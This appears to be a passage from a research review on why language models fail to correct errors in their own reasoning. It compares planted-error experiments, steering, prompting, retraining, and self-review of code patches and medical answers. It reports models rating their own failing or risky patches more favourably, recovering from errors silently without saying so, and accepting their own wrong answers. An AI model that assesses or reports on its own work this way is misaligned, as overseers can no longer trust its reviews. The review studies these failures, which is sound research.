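At least one label produced a statistically significant gain in ten of the 12 settings, and the largest gain per setting ranged from 23 to 93 points. The two exceptions, gpt-oss-20B and the multiple-choice logic, had high baselines and so less room to improve. Nine settings still had a significant gain after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In a smaller check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the claim every time under every label, including the baseline, so it had no room to improve.

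Each of the 30 tasks is worth 3.3 points, and the baseline varied between runs. When Chen and colleagues reran Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic for a comparison with other correction methods, its baseline was 30.0% instead of 16.7%, even though they used the same nominally deterministic setting. The gain from the memory block was about the same in both runs. Differences of a few tasks therefore mean little, but noise of this size is too small to explain the largest gains.

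The choice of tasks also favours the relabelling. Chen and colleagues kept tasks on which the agent had already failed to correct a claim in its own thoughts. They did not look for tasks on which it would have caught the claim in its thoughts but missed it in a user message. The average gain over all tasks could therefore be much smaller.

The labels had very different effects. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B usually flagged a false claim in a memory block but almost never flagged the same claim from a calculator, so presenting a claim as coming from outside the agent was not enough to make the agent flag it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a label works best when the claim is the kind of content that usually appears under it.

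### Which part of the relabelling matters

Compared with the baseline, the relabelled copy repeated the claim, put it closer to the instruction, set it apart from the surrounding reasoning and gave it a new source. Chen and colleagues separated these factors for Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic.

| Presentation of the false claim | Explicitly corrected |
|---|---|
| Original thought block only | 16.7% |
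| Second copy, in another thought block | 23.3% |
| Copy in square brackets | 33.3% |
| Copy after the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Copy between meaningless tags, with no role | 40.0% |
| Copy in a user message | 43.3% |
| Copy in a calculator response | 43.3% |
| Copy in a system message, with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| Copy in a system message, tagged "memory" | 70.0% |

Repetition and position explain little of the memory block's effect. Putting a second copy in a thought block at the same point as the memory block raised the rate by 6.7 points, or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The memory block did 46.7 points better than this duplicate.

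In the last step of Chen and colleagues' ladder, the correction rate rose from 40.0% with meaningless tags and no role to 70.0% with the memory block. They describe this rise as the contribution of the role tag, but the decisive factor was the word on the tag, as they conclude in an appendix. In their other control, the system message carried a nonsense tag instead of "memory", and the rate was 30.0%, no better than with square brackets. The system role on its own therefore added nothing measurable. Other meaningful words in the same place, such as "note", "context" and "retrieved", gave rates of 50.0% to 63.3%. The user message and the calculator response each produced only one more correction in 30 than the tags with no role.

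For this model and task type, putting a visible boundary around the claim increased correction about as much as attributing it to a user or a tool. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's broader claim that the role label controls correction. But the researchers ran these controls in only one setting. Llama-3.3-70B's correction rate rose from 0% to 60% when the claim appeared in a user message, and without the same controls we can't tell how much of that increase brackets alone would have produced.

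General warnings did not help much. Chen and colleagues left the claim in the thought block and replaced the audit instruction with one of three prompts. The rate was 3.3% with a warning that previous thoughts might contain errors, 0% with a warning that the intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, and 23.3% with an instruction to restate the intermediate results and then verify them. The agent usually recomputed the answer correctly but did not name the false claim. Self-Refine, a published method that has a model criticise and revise its own work, also scored lower than the audit instruction on both large open models, but much higher on GPT-4o.

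The advantage of the memory block also depended on the wording of the audit, ranging from 6.7 to 53.3 points over five versions. It was smallest when the instruction asked the agent to point out any wrong value "by name", which raised the baseline to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this request had some of the same effect as the label. It may have, but the rate with the memory block also fell from 70.0% to 40.0%, which a higher baseline would not cause.

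In a more direct check on commitment, the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic and relabelled the claim either immediately or one turn later, a difference they call commitment depth. The label worked just as well after the extra turn. The gain from the memory block was 87 points with immediate relabelling and 93 a turn later, and the gain from the user message was 60 and 70 points, respectively.

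This is little evidence about whether the agent had become committed. If commitment grows with investment, the agent should flag the claim in its own thoughts less often as time passes. But in the baseline, Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of the claims at the earlier point, so the rate could not fall. One more turn is also a small investment, and the agent had neither chosen the claim nor argued for it.

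Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, on tasks that the agent had solved correctly. They planted a false claim and counted how often the agent's final answer adopted it. Qwen2.5-72B adopted about 83% of false arithmetic claims when they appeared in its own thought block, but at most 3.3% when the same claims came from a user, a calculator or a memory block. This is stronger evidence of an asymmetry than the flagging rates, because the source of the claim changed the agent's final answer.

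This need not be evidence of commitment. An agent keeps notes to use as premises for its next step, whereas an unexplained message that contradicts its working gives it a reason to check. Much of the resistance to outside claims also disappeared when the prompt told the agent to treat the memory as true and not verify it, with adoption rising from 3.3% to 70%. The agent relied heavily on a claim it had never held once it was told the claim was true. This fits the possibility that the agent uses a text's presented author as evidence of how reliable the text is.

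### Addressability

Chen and colleagues explain their results by addressability, the agent's ability to treat a particular claim as a separate item it can name and reject. On their account, the agent can check the false claim but has not learned to single out a piece of its own reasoning and dispute it. Chat training gives it practice in answering messages from users, tools and the system, so when one of those messages contains a copy of the claim, the agent can reply that the memory gives a certain value and that the value is wrong.

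The account explains why a second copy inside the thought block had so little effect. It also explains why the general warnings failed, since they didn't specify what the agent should be suspicious of. It doesn't require a motive, because an agent that could not dispute its own claims would leave harmless claims unchallenged as well as valued ones.

The weakness of the addressability explanation is that it stays close to what the experiment measured. The judge gave credit only if the agent identified the claim as wrong, and the label "memory" makes the claim easier to refer to. Part of the gain may come from having that wording available, with no change in how the agent assesses the claim. A better test would label a passage inside the thought block and refer to that label in the audit instruction. If addressability is the cause, the agent should then reject the claim about as often as it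 does in a memory block, even though the claim is still presented as its own. Chen and colleagues proposed this experiment but did not run it.

### Errors corrected without comment

An agent may fail to flag an error because it missed the error or because it worked around it without saying so. Chen and colleagues rescored the two largest open models on the arithmetic tasks by whether their final answers were right. In the baseline condition, Qwen2.5-72B flagged the false claim in 16.7% of tasks but gave the right final answer in 76.7%. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the claim but gave the right final answer in 70.0% of tasks.

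Relabelling the claim did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers. With the memory block, Llama-3.3-70B went from flagging none of the claims to flagging 86.7% of them. Its final answers were right in 56.7% of tasks, down from 70.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. With the calculator label, it flagged only 3.3% of the claims, yet 86.7% of its final answers were right, the highest rate of all. Evidently it usually did not rely on the calculator's claim but rarely said so, and its flagging rate alone would wrongly suggest that it had relied on the claim.

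The distinction between open and silent recovery predates these experiments. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) sorted successful recoveries from planted errors into several kinds, including responses that named the error, simply redid the calculation, or reached the correct value without showing how.

Silent recovery, in which the final answer is right although the reasoning ends in a wrong result, can be the usual outcome. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of four open models and scored the conclusion of the reasoning separately from the final answer. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models recovered silently in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error explicitly in fewer than 6%. In one case the reasoning concluded $20, but the model correctly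 answered $18. Qwen3-4B recovered explicitly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%. Silent recovery also occurred when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not just solving the problem again.

The models recovered much less often from their own errors. Without planted errors, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the grade-school problems. The model still gave the right final answer on about one in nine of those, or 1.9% of all the problems. The other three models gave the right answer after 5% to 9% of their wrong conclusions. As in Tsui's comparison, a model's own errors fall on problems that are hard for it, so these rates do not isolate the effect of authorship, but they show that a high recovery rate on planted errors is a poor guide to the rate on natural ones.

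A model's internal activations may also contain information about an error that the model neither mentions nor acts on. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' activations to predict whether a line of reasoning was correct. It scored 0.95 on the area measure that Khullar and colleagues used for code patches, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59. When asked, the models rated their confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for correct reasoning.

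The evidence supports a weaker claim than Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that models internally detect their errors while expressing confidence in them. The classifier was already fairly accurate (0.79) after the first reasoning step, perhaps often before any error had occurred, so it may have picked up signs that a problem was hard for the model. The researchers also could not use the signal to correct the errors. Still, when a model doesn't mention an error, we can't infer that nothing in its processing distinguished the faulty reasoning from sound reasoning.

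A model's silence about an error is also ambiguous evidence of motive. A model protecting its position would be expected to keep the wrong answer, but in the baseline condition the two largest open models mostly gave up the false claim without acknowledging the error. They might have done so to appear consistent, but they might equally have learned to produce polished text that does not mention earlier mistakes.

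### Whether the planted claim is the model's position

The model in each experiment had not chosen the false claim or argued for it, and had no reason to prefer it. Chen and colleagues inserted the claim into the agent's own reasoning, so an agent protecting the position it had reached would have had good reason to reject the claim. Models can also sometimes tell that they did not write the text in their turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some recent models notice planted answers that contradict their usual preferences, and that models often return to those preferences without mentioning the planted answer.

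Motivated commitment can therefore explain the results only if a model becomes committed to any text that appears in its turn, and a trained habit would explain them equally well. If a model can be committed only to a position it worked out itself, the results are not evidence for or against motivated commitment.

### Missing controls with sound claims

Every item in both studies contains an error, so the studies cannot show how often the models would have objected to a correct claim in a user message or a memory block.

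Tsui's scoring gives some protection against rewarding indiscriminate objections, because a model earned credit only by reaching the right answer. But a model too ready to dispute users might also have abandoned correct solutions, and the test would not have recorded this.

The omission is more serious for the role labels. As in Li's detection test, an agent that rejected everything in a memory block would have scored 100%. Chen and colleagues say that they did not test correct claims, but they think false corrections are unlikely because agents adopted false claims from outside sources at most 3.3% of the time. That low rate does not show that false corrections are unlikely, because an agent that rejected every outside claim would also adopt very few false ones. In the restaurant experiment described earlier, one model's false alarms rose sharply while its detection of errors hardly changed.

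The experiment lacks an easy control, which is to plant the true claim 5 × 16 = 80 in both the agent's own thoughts and a memory block. If the agent also rejected this claim much more often in the memory block, at least part of the gain would come from a lower threshold for objecting to memory blocks. If it rejected only the false answer, 96, the label would have made the agent better at distinguishing false claims from true ones.

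## Steering, prompting and retraining that change the asymmetry

Moving an error from one message to another changes how a model responds, but it doesn't show what inside the model causes the change. Researchers have looked for the cause by altering the model's internal state, adding a word to its reply, or training it further.

### The conversational-role direction

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers, the model's activations at that point. Tsui recorded these activations at the last token of each planted error, once with the error in the model's own message and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two is what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction:

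d = average of (activations with error in own message − activations with error in user's message)

The wrong text is identical in both conditions, so its content largely cancels out. Models process text from left to right, so nothing after the error can affect the activations there. The direction therefore mainly reflects the marker that opens an assistant message, which comes before the error in only one condition. From the middle layers onward, directions computed from different problem sets were more similar than expected by chance.

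Tsui then had two models continue from an error in their own message while subtracting a multiple of d from the layer 13 activations at the last error token. This pushes the activations towards those the model has when the error is in a user's message. One control used a random direction of the same size, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The other used the reversed direction, which should have made correction rarer. Tsui computed d from the word problems and used it unchanged on the other two sets. The table gives accuracy for a shift of three times d.

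| Model | Items | No steering | Role direction | Random direction | Reversed direction | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trivial questions | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Word problems | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harder problems | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trivial questions | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
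| Qwen2.5-7B | Word problems | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harder problems | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 57.6% |

The role direction did significantly better than the random control direction in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on trivial questions, where the gap was already small and the reversed direction worked just as well. On trivial questions, the random direction cut Llama's accuracy from 13.6% to zero, so the role direction's gain there is better measured against the unsteered model (35 points) than against the control (49 points).

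These figures don't fully support Tsui's conclusion that the direction gates self-correction. Subtracting d once moves the average activations in the own-message condition to the average for the user's message, but it raised accuracy on the word problems only from 1.9% to 3.4% for Llama and from 19.0% to 25.6% for Qwen. Even the tripled shift closed only about 38% of Llama's gap on those problems and 18% of Qwen's. The rest of the gap probably depends on other layers and positions, since the model can still attend to the assistant marker as it writes each new token.

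Stronger steering can also reduce accuracy. At five times d, Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%, although Qwen's on the word problems rose to 60.8%. Llama also occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant message before correcting the error, as if the text before it had been a user's message. This suggests that the direction carries information about whose turn it is.

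Tsui claims only that the direction represents conversational role, and the evidence doesn't show that it represents authorship. A direction for authorship would come from a different comparison. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) describes one built by contrasting a model's activations on its own texts with its activations on human texts. Removing this direction at layer 16 reduced how often the model claimed authorship from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text.

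Steering results are also easy to overinterpret, because a direction can control what a model reports about authorship without distinguishing its own text from anyone else's. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) steered a model along a direction based on its uncertainty about the next token. This moved the probability that the model claimed authorship from about 0.05 to 0.99, for human-written summaries as much as for its own.

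### A probe that found nothing

Chen and colleagues looked for a sign of their relabelling in Qwen2.5-72B's activations. They averaged the final-layer activations over the end of the prompt, in 30 arithmetic tasks under five conditions, and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the model would explicitly correct the false claim. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time, the same as if it had always predicted no correction.

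The most likely reason is that the probe was too weak. The model corrected the claim in 70% of tasks with the memory block and in fewer than half under every other condition. A classifier that used only the presence of the memory block would have been right 65.3% of the time. The probe scored lower than that even though the activations covered the text containing the block, perhaps because it had only 150 examples of 8,192 numbers each. Chen and colleagues did find that relabelling shifted the activations slightly, and they say locating the change would require examining each layer.

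### Adding "Wait"

Tsui's simplest intervention was to add the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own message and let the model continue. Across the 14 open models, this reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. Two other words also raised average accuracy.

| Items | No added word | "However" | "But" | "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 89.7% | 92.2% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
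| Word problems | 18.3% | 60.2% | 61.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder problems | 20.0% | 43.8% | 43.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

None of these words indicates where the error is or what the right answer is, so the models must already have been able to fix most of the errors. But without correct items as controls, we can't tell how often "Wait" would have led a model to abandon a right answer.

Tsui tested whether "Wait" works through the conversational-role direction, d, by measuring how far it moves the activations along d in layer 13. On a scale where −1 is a full shift to the user's-message condition, "Wait" produced an average shift of −0.09 in Llama and −0.01 in Qwen. Even a full shift had little effect on the word problems, so these small shifts cannot explain the improvement. Tsui infers that "Wait" works by a nearly independent route, probably an association from pretraining between such words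 and passages that re-examine something. However, the measurement covers only one direction in one layer, and the two routes may still meet later in the network.

Chen and colleagues argue that the role matters, not the word "Wait". In 10 of their 12 settings, putting "Wait" before the false claim in a user message produced no more corrections than the same message without it. But in those messages "Wait" was part of the user's text, whereas in Tsui's test the model had to continue writing after it. If "Wait" works by shaping what the model writes next, we would expect it to have a much larger effect in the model's own message.

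Reasoning models often write "wait" to introduce a check when they have not found an error. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses before the probability of the final answer jumps, when the model is still exploring, from later uses, when it is usually double-checking or restating a result. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found a small set of internal features that make the word more or less likely in a distilled DeepSeek model and its base version.

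Ordinary chat models can also interrupt and correct themselves within their own turn without help. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B into writing off-topic text, and it sometimes broke off, objected to what it had written and returned to the question. Internal features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary correct answers. However, going off topic may be a much stronger trigger for self-correction than an arithmetic error.

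### Examples of correction in training

Tsui attributes the blind spot to a lack of self-correction in chat training data. In five common datasets, 95% of examples contained at most one word from a list of words that often introduce a correction. In two collections of text by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Length explains part of the difference, because reasoning traces are long and the counts aren't adjusted for that. The list also includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses.

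Tsui tested the explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. When the error was in the model's own message, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions, from 1.9% to 36.3% on the word problems, and from 2.0% to 23.2% on the harder problems.

Most of the improvement was real, but the percentage reduction slightly overstates it, because a blind spot also shrinks if the model gets worse at fixing the user's errors. Accuracy on those errors fell from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial questions and from 65.2% to 55.6% on the word problems.

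More than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, so the model probably learned to correct errors in general rather than to do better arithmetic. After a further training run, Tsui credited much of the reduction to the error-correcting content. However, the solutions left in that run still eliminated wrong multiple-choice options, which resembles correcting an error.

The experiment shows that such examples can reduce the gap, but not that their absence caused it. Testing the causal claim would require training two copies of the same base model on chat data that differed only in whether it contained corrections.

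### Reasoning models and planted errors

Reasoning models, which have had far more of this kind of training, show a small or negative blind spot in Tsui's test. A 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces did slightly better on the word problems and harder problems when the error was in its own message. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the blind spot was near zero on the harder problems but 49% on the trivial questions.

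The Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because the same weights can run with or without a reasoning phase. Qwen3-14B recovered from an average of 11.7% of the errors in its own message with the phase off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with the phase off raised the average to 86.8%. The model could correct most of the errors in either mode, but usually did so only when the reasoning phase or the added word led it to re-examine its message.

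Reasoning doesn't always remove the effect of a role label. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B with reasoning on, and it still flagged the false claim 30 percentage points more often when the claim was in a memory block. They counted explicit objections, while Tsui counted right answers, so reasoning might close the gap on one measure and not the other.

Reasoning models also don't always recover better from their own errors than ordinary chat models do. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but chat models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test. On two other tests the recovery rates were similar, and the reasoning models scored higher because they made fewer errors.

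### A theory of error growth

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation that does not require the model to have a motive or a trained habit of ignoring its own turn. They assume that the model's internal state at each step is its previous state plus an update, that small changes in the state have bounded effects, and that the matrix describing how such changes spread has a single largest eigenvalue.

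If J_t describes how a small change in the state at one step alters the state at the next, the combined effect over T steps is the product of these matrices:

F = J_T × … × J_2 × J_1

The spectral radius of F, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is 1.2, each application of F enlarges a disturbance along the corresponding direction by 20%, and if ρ is 0.8, it shrinks the disturbance by 20%. The main theorem is that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. On this account, an error in the model's own output is a disturbance that never fades, and it makes the wrong continuation at least as probable as the right one. An error in a user's message enters as ordinary input, which the model can compare with an undisturbed state.

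The theory's assumptions don't fit the experiments it is meant to explain. Tsui inserted both kinds of error as text, so neither disturbed the model's internal state in the sense the theorem requires. The theory also assumes that each token's state is the previous token's state plus an update. But these models are transformers, which add updates between layers and pass information between tokens through attention.

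Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation of "Wait" conflicts with their main theorem. They claim that a word triggers correction if the relative size of the disturbance it causes exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). In their proof, they first derive the opposite inequality, then reverse it without a clear justification. The blind spot is supposed to occur when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word would trigger correction. They acknowledge this and say that further training must first lower ρ, but "Wait" worked in Tsui's models without further training. To match the "Wait" result, they set ρ to 0.95, a value at which their theorem rules out a blind spot.

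The reported tests give the theorem little support. Petrova and Vejsiu say their predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2%, but the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, and the 3.2% figure comes from a line fitted to the data. They also report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four language models, the same as Tsui's average for 14, but their four individual values (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%.

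### What removing the gap can show

Because the single word "Wait" closes the gap, the gap looks more like a lack of practice at self-correction than a defence of the answer. The word gives the model no evidence against its answer, so a model protecting that answer could still check the working and approve it, but the models usually corrected the error. Chen and colleagues also attribute the gap to a lack of practice, and suggest that a model told to audit its own reasoning has learned only to work out the answer again.

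But writers often use "Wait" when they have a doubt, so a model that continues text consistently will tend to write what usually follows one. A model committed to whatever appears in its turn would also be committed to the inserted doubt. The result is therefore evidence mainly against a commitment strong enough to survive a hint of hesitation. A sharper test would have the model argue for its own answer before "Wait" appears, and would compare "Wait" with a word that prompts more text without implying doubt, such as "Also".

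The retraining result is less decisive, because training can both instil a disposition and later remove it. Examples of writers changing their minds could supply a missing habit of self-correction, but they could also weaken a tendency, learned from polished answers, for the model to stand by what it had written. The errors that remain after retraining would be more informative, especially if most of them undermined the model's conclusion. Tsui's scoring could not show this, because it counted only whether the final answer was right.

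All of these interventions also worked on planted errors. Tsui did not report trying steering or "Wait" on the models' own errors, where a model would have had its own position to defend.

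## Models reviewing work they really produced

Planting an error can only test how a model treats a position someone else gave it. Other studies have a model write something and then review its own work. A model's own errors are mostly on hard problems, so one fair comparison is to keep its text fixed and change where the model reads it.

### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues had models review code they had written themselves. The problems came from SWE-bench, a set of real issues reported to software projects. The researchers kept only problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote its patch in one attempt, and the project's own tests determined whether it worked. The model also rated the patch's correctness on a scale up to 10.

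In the fresh context, the user presented the patch as "a proposed code patch". In the next-turn condition, the researchers put the patch back into the conversation as the model's previous message, and the user asked for a rating of "the above patch". In the same-turn condition, the researchers asked the model in a single request to write a patch and then rate "your patch". All ten models gave more favourable ratings when the work appeared in their own turn, though not in every kind of task.

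The clearest figures are GPT-5's areas under the curve, given earlier, which were 0.99 in the fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Given one working and one failing patch, GPT-5 would rate the failing one higher in about 1 of 100 pairs in the fresh context, 8 in the next turn and 11 in the same turn, counting a tie as half an error. Because GPT-5 recognised almost all of the failing patches in the fresh context, neither a capability limit nor a shared blind spot can explain why it rated the same patches less accurately in the other two settings.

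The upper limit of the scale could explain part of the larger rise in ratings for failing patches. A working patch that scores 9 can rise by only one point, while a failing patch that scores 6 can rise by four. A uniform increase in leniency could therefore push working and failing patches together at the top of the scale, and the resulting ties would lower the area under the curve even if the model could still tell the patches apart. Comparing only patches rated well below the maximum would help show whether this is happening.

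The same-turn figure is also hard to interpret because a reasoning model usually thinks before its visible response begins, so it may score the finished patch without thinking again. In the next turn it can think again, and most of the loss remained there. The paper also describes the same-turn condition in two ways. Its methods section describes the model writing the patch and the score in one response, while its list of limitations refers to patches from a model that had not also been asked for a rating. The next-turn result is safer to rely on, although there too the model saw its patch without the reasoning that had produced it.

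In other tests, the models rated the risk of code or computer actions, and they often gave lower ratings when the code or action appeared in their own turn.

### The real author and the stated author

In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, ratings rose most when the rater had written the patch itself. When another model had written it, ratings often didn't rise. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, separated GPT-5's working and failing patches with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 even when they appeared in its own previous turn. A developer who tested a reviewer only on patches it hadn't written would therefore miss the problem.

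In the off-diagonal cases, another model's patch sits in the rater's turn, much like a planted error. Tsui found large effects of chat role on planted errors, as did Chen and colleagues, so it is surprising that role alone did so little here. The most likely reason is that the user pointed to one patch and asked for a rating, so the model did not have to interrupt itself or work out which text was in doubt. Tsui's models had no instruction to check anything, and Chen and colleagues' agents had to pick a false claim out of their own notes. Addressability, Chen and colleagues' proposed explanation, therefore cannot account for the gap that remained in the code review.

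The raters may also not have treated the foreign patches as their own, since models sometimes notice planted text. Wang and colleagues found that some models claim coding work as their own more readily when it succeeded than when it failed.

Telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a fresh context and either told the rater that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. A model's average risk ratings under the three prompts typically lay within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale, while its ratings of patches in its own turn fell well outside that range. Half a point is too small to explain those shifts, but it is not negligible, since the label effect that Chae and colleagues measured on creative work was 0.43 points on a seven-point scale.

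This is evidence against the version of motivated commitment in which a model protects whatever it believes is its own work. The remaining version requires that the work appear in the model's own turn and, usually, that the model wrote it. A defender of the first version could reply that a model in a fresh context has no reason to believe the authorship label, because it has no record of writing the patch.

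Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, the bias did not change consistently. This is one model on one task, but the result contrasts with the small gaps that reasoning models showed on planted errors. Reasoning may have helped there by leading models to re-examine text that nobody had asked them to check, whereas in the code review the user had already asked for a check. In a few cases the bias did weaken with longer reasoning. The researchers attribute this to their removal of the reasoning behind the model's text, which made the text less like a continuation of the model's own work.

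### Accepting a correction that a program has verified

A model that overrates its work might still accept a good correction to it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing a reply in capital letters or including a particular word. Models wrote drafts, and the program identified those that broke an instruction. The researchers then generated small edits to these drafts and kept one per draft that the program had confirmed corrected the error without breaking any other instruction.

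The author of the draft decided whether to accept the edit within its own conversation, with the original request and its draft in view. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation, where the prompt introduced the text neutrally as "a draft response". Neither model knew that a program had verified the edit. Each decided three times, and the measure was the difference in how often they said no:

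gap = rejection rate of authors − rejection rate of fresh models

A higher rejection rate among authors than among fresh models would mean that authors resist valid corrections to their own drafts. Across 85 drafts by four models, authors rejected 15.3% of the edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%, a gap of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7).

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by the author | Rejected by a fresh model | Gap |
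|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |

The models that wrote the drafts all have rejection rates close to 15%, while the fresh models' rates range from 8.8% to 43.6%. The fresh model always came from a different family, so the gap may reflect differences in strictness as well as in who wrote the draft. Guey and Bougault recognise this weakness in the design. The 13 Llama drafts account for most of the overall result, and without them the gap shrinks to about −1 point.

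This confound could also hide a model's resistance to corrections of its own work. If Llama would have rejected only 5% of the edits in a fresh context, then the 15.4% it rejected as the author would show such resistance, but it would still look unusually willing to accept corrections when compared with stricter models. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other model family judge each draft. A more direct control would be to give the draft and the edit to the author model itself in a fresh context.

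The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 4 points, so a study of this precision would detect a true gap of 11 points about four times in five but would usually miss a gap of 5. Guey and Bougault say that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The interval excludes a defensive gap of more than 2.7 points only if the fresh models were on average as strict as the models that wrote the work would have been without their history.

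Two pilots led to this design. The first used labels instead of real authorship. Researchers told GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku either that they had written the draft or that another model had. The models accepted 44.3% of the fixes when told the draft was their own and 43.5% when told it was another model's. This pilot covered only 11 drafts, and the models saw several fixes for each, so in about half of their rejections they objected that another edit had already solved the problem. The second pilot used real authorship and one fix per draft. Over 27 drafts, the models that had written them and fresh models both accepted 84.0% of the fixes, with an interval of 13.6 points either way.

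The second pilot also gave a slight hint that authors were harder on their own drafts. In six drafts the author rejected a fix that the fresh model accepted, and in four the reverse happened. The pattern did not recur in the larger study, where the counts were nine and ten. Even a clear positive gap would have been ambiguous, because Guey and Bougault read it as a sign that the author was either defending the draft or holding it to a stricter standard.

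GPT-4o mini classified the reasons models gave for the 39 rejections of edits to their own work. In 38 cases, the model objected to a flaw in the edit, for example that it included the required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme. In the other case, the model said it preferred the original. Some of the objections may have been correct, because the program checked whether the edits followed the instructions, not the quality of the verse. But we would also expect a model protecting its work to cite flaws in the edit, since "I prefer mine" is a poor argument. The reasons would be more informative if fresh models had given different ones for the same edits.

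The pilots also had no bad edits to serve as controls. The first produced none, and the later ones tested only verified fixes. An author that accepted every suggestion from a user would have appeared free of bias, so a tendency to please the user could have offset a tendency to protect the draft.

### Verifying answers without knowing who gave them

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like strong leniency in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered questions from five collections and then judged, in a fresh context, whether each answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

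A model that accepts most answers would produce this figure no matter who wrote them. Jin and colleagues therefore had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, making 122,364 judgments. Their statistical model adjusted for how readily each judge accepted answers and how plausible each author's errors were. After these adjustments, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it. If a judge accepted 60% of comparable wrong answers by other models, it would accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

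The prompt hid the author's identity, and the fresh context contained no record of the model having answered. The experiment therefore varied which model wrote the answer without telling the judge which one had. A model may misread a scan the same way when it answers and when it judges, whereas another model's wrong answer may conflict with its own reading. This is enough to explain the result. On a yes-or-no question, two models may give the same wrong answer, and the judge then can't tell from the text which answer is its own.

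Jin and colleagues provide direct evidence for this explanation. For 1,503 wrong answers, they asked the same model the question again without showing it the earlier answer. Only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. In 75.7% of cases, the model repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. Some calls used deterministic decoding, which makes repetition more likely even when a model is unsure, so the figure may overstate how fixed the errors were. Still, the models seldom answered correctly even when they had no earlier answer in view to defend.

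The same idea can explain why the models also favoured their own correct answers. In a smaller set of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, Jin and colleagues measured how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models'.

| Judge | Odds ratio for own wrong answers, full set | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers, smaller set | Extra acceptance of own correct answers, smaller set |
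|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 points | 13.1 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 points | 12.9 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 points | 4.8 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 points | 8.1 points |

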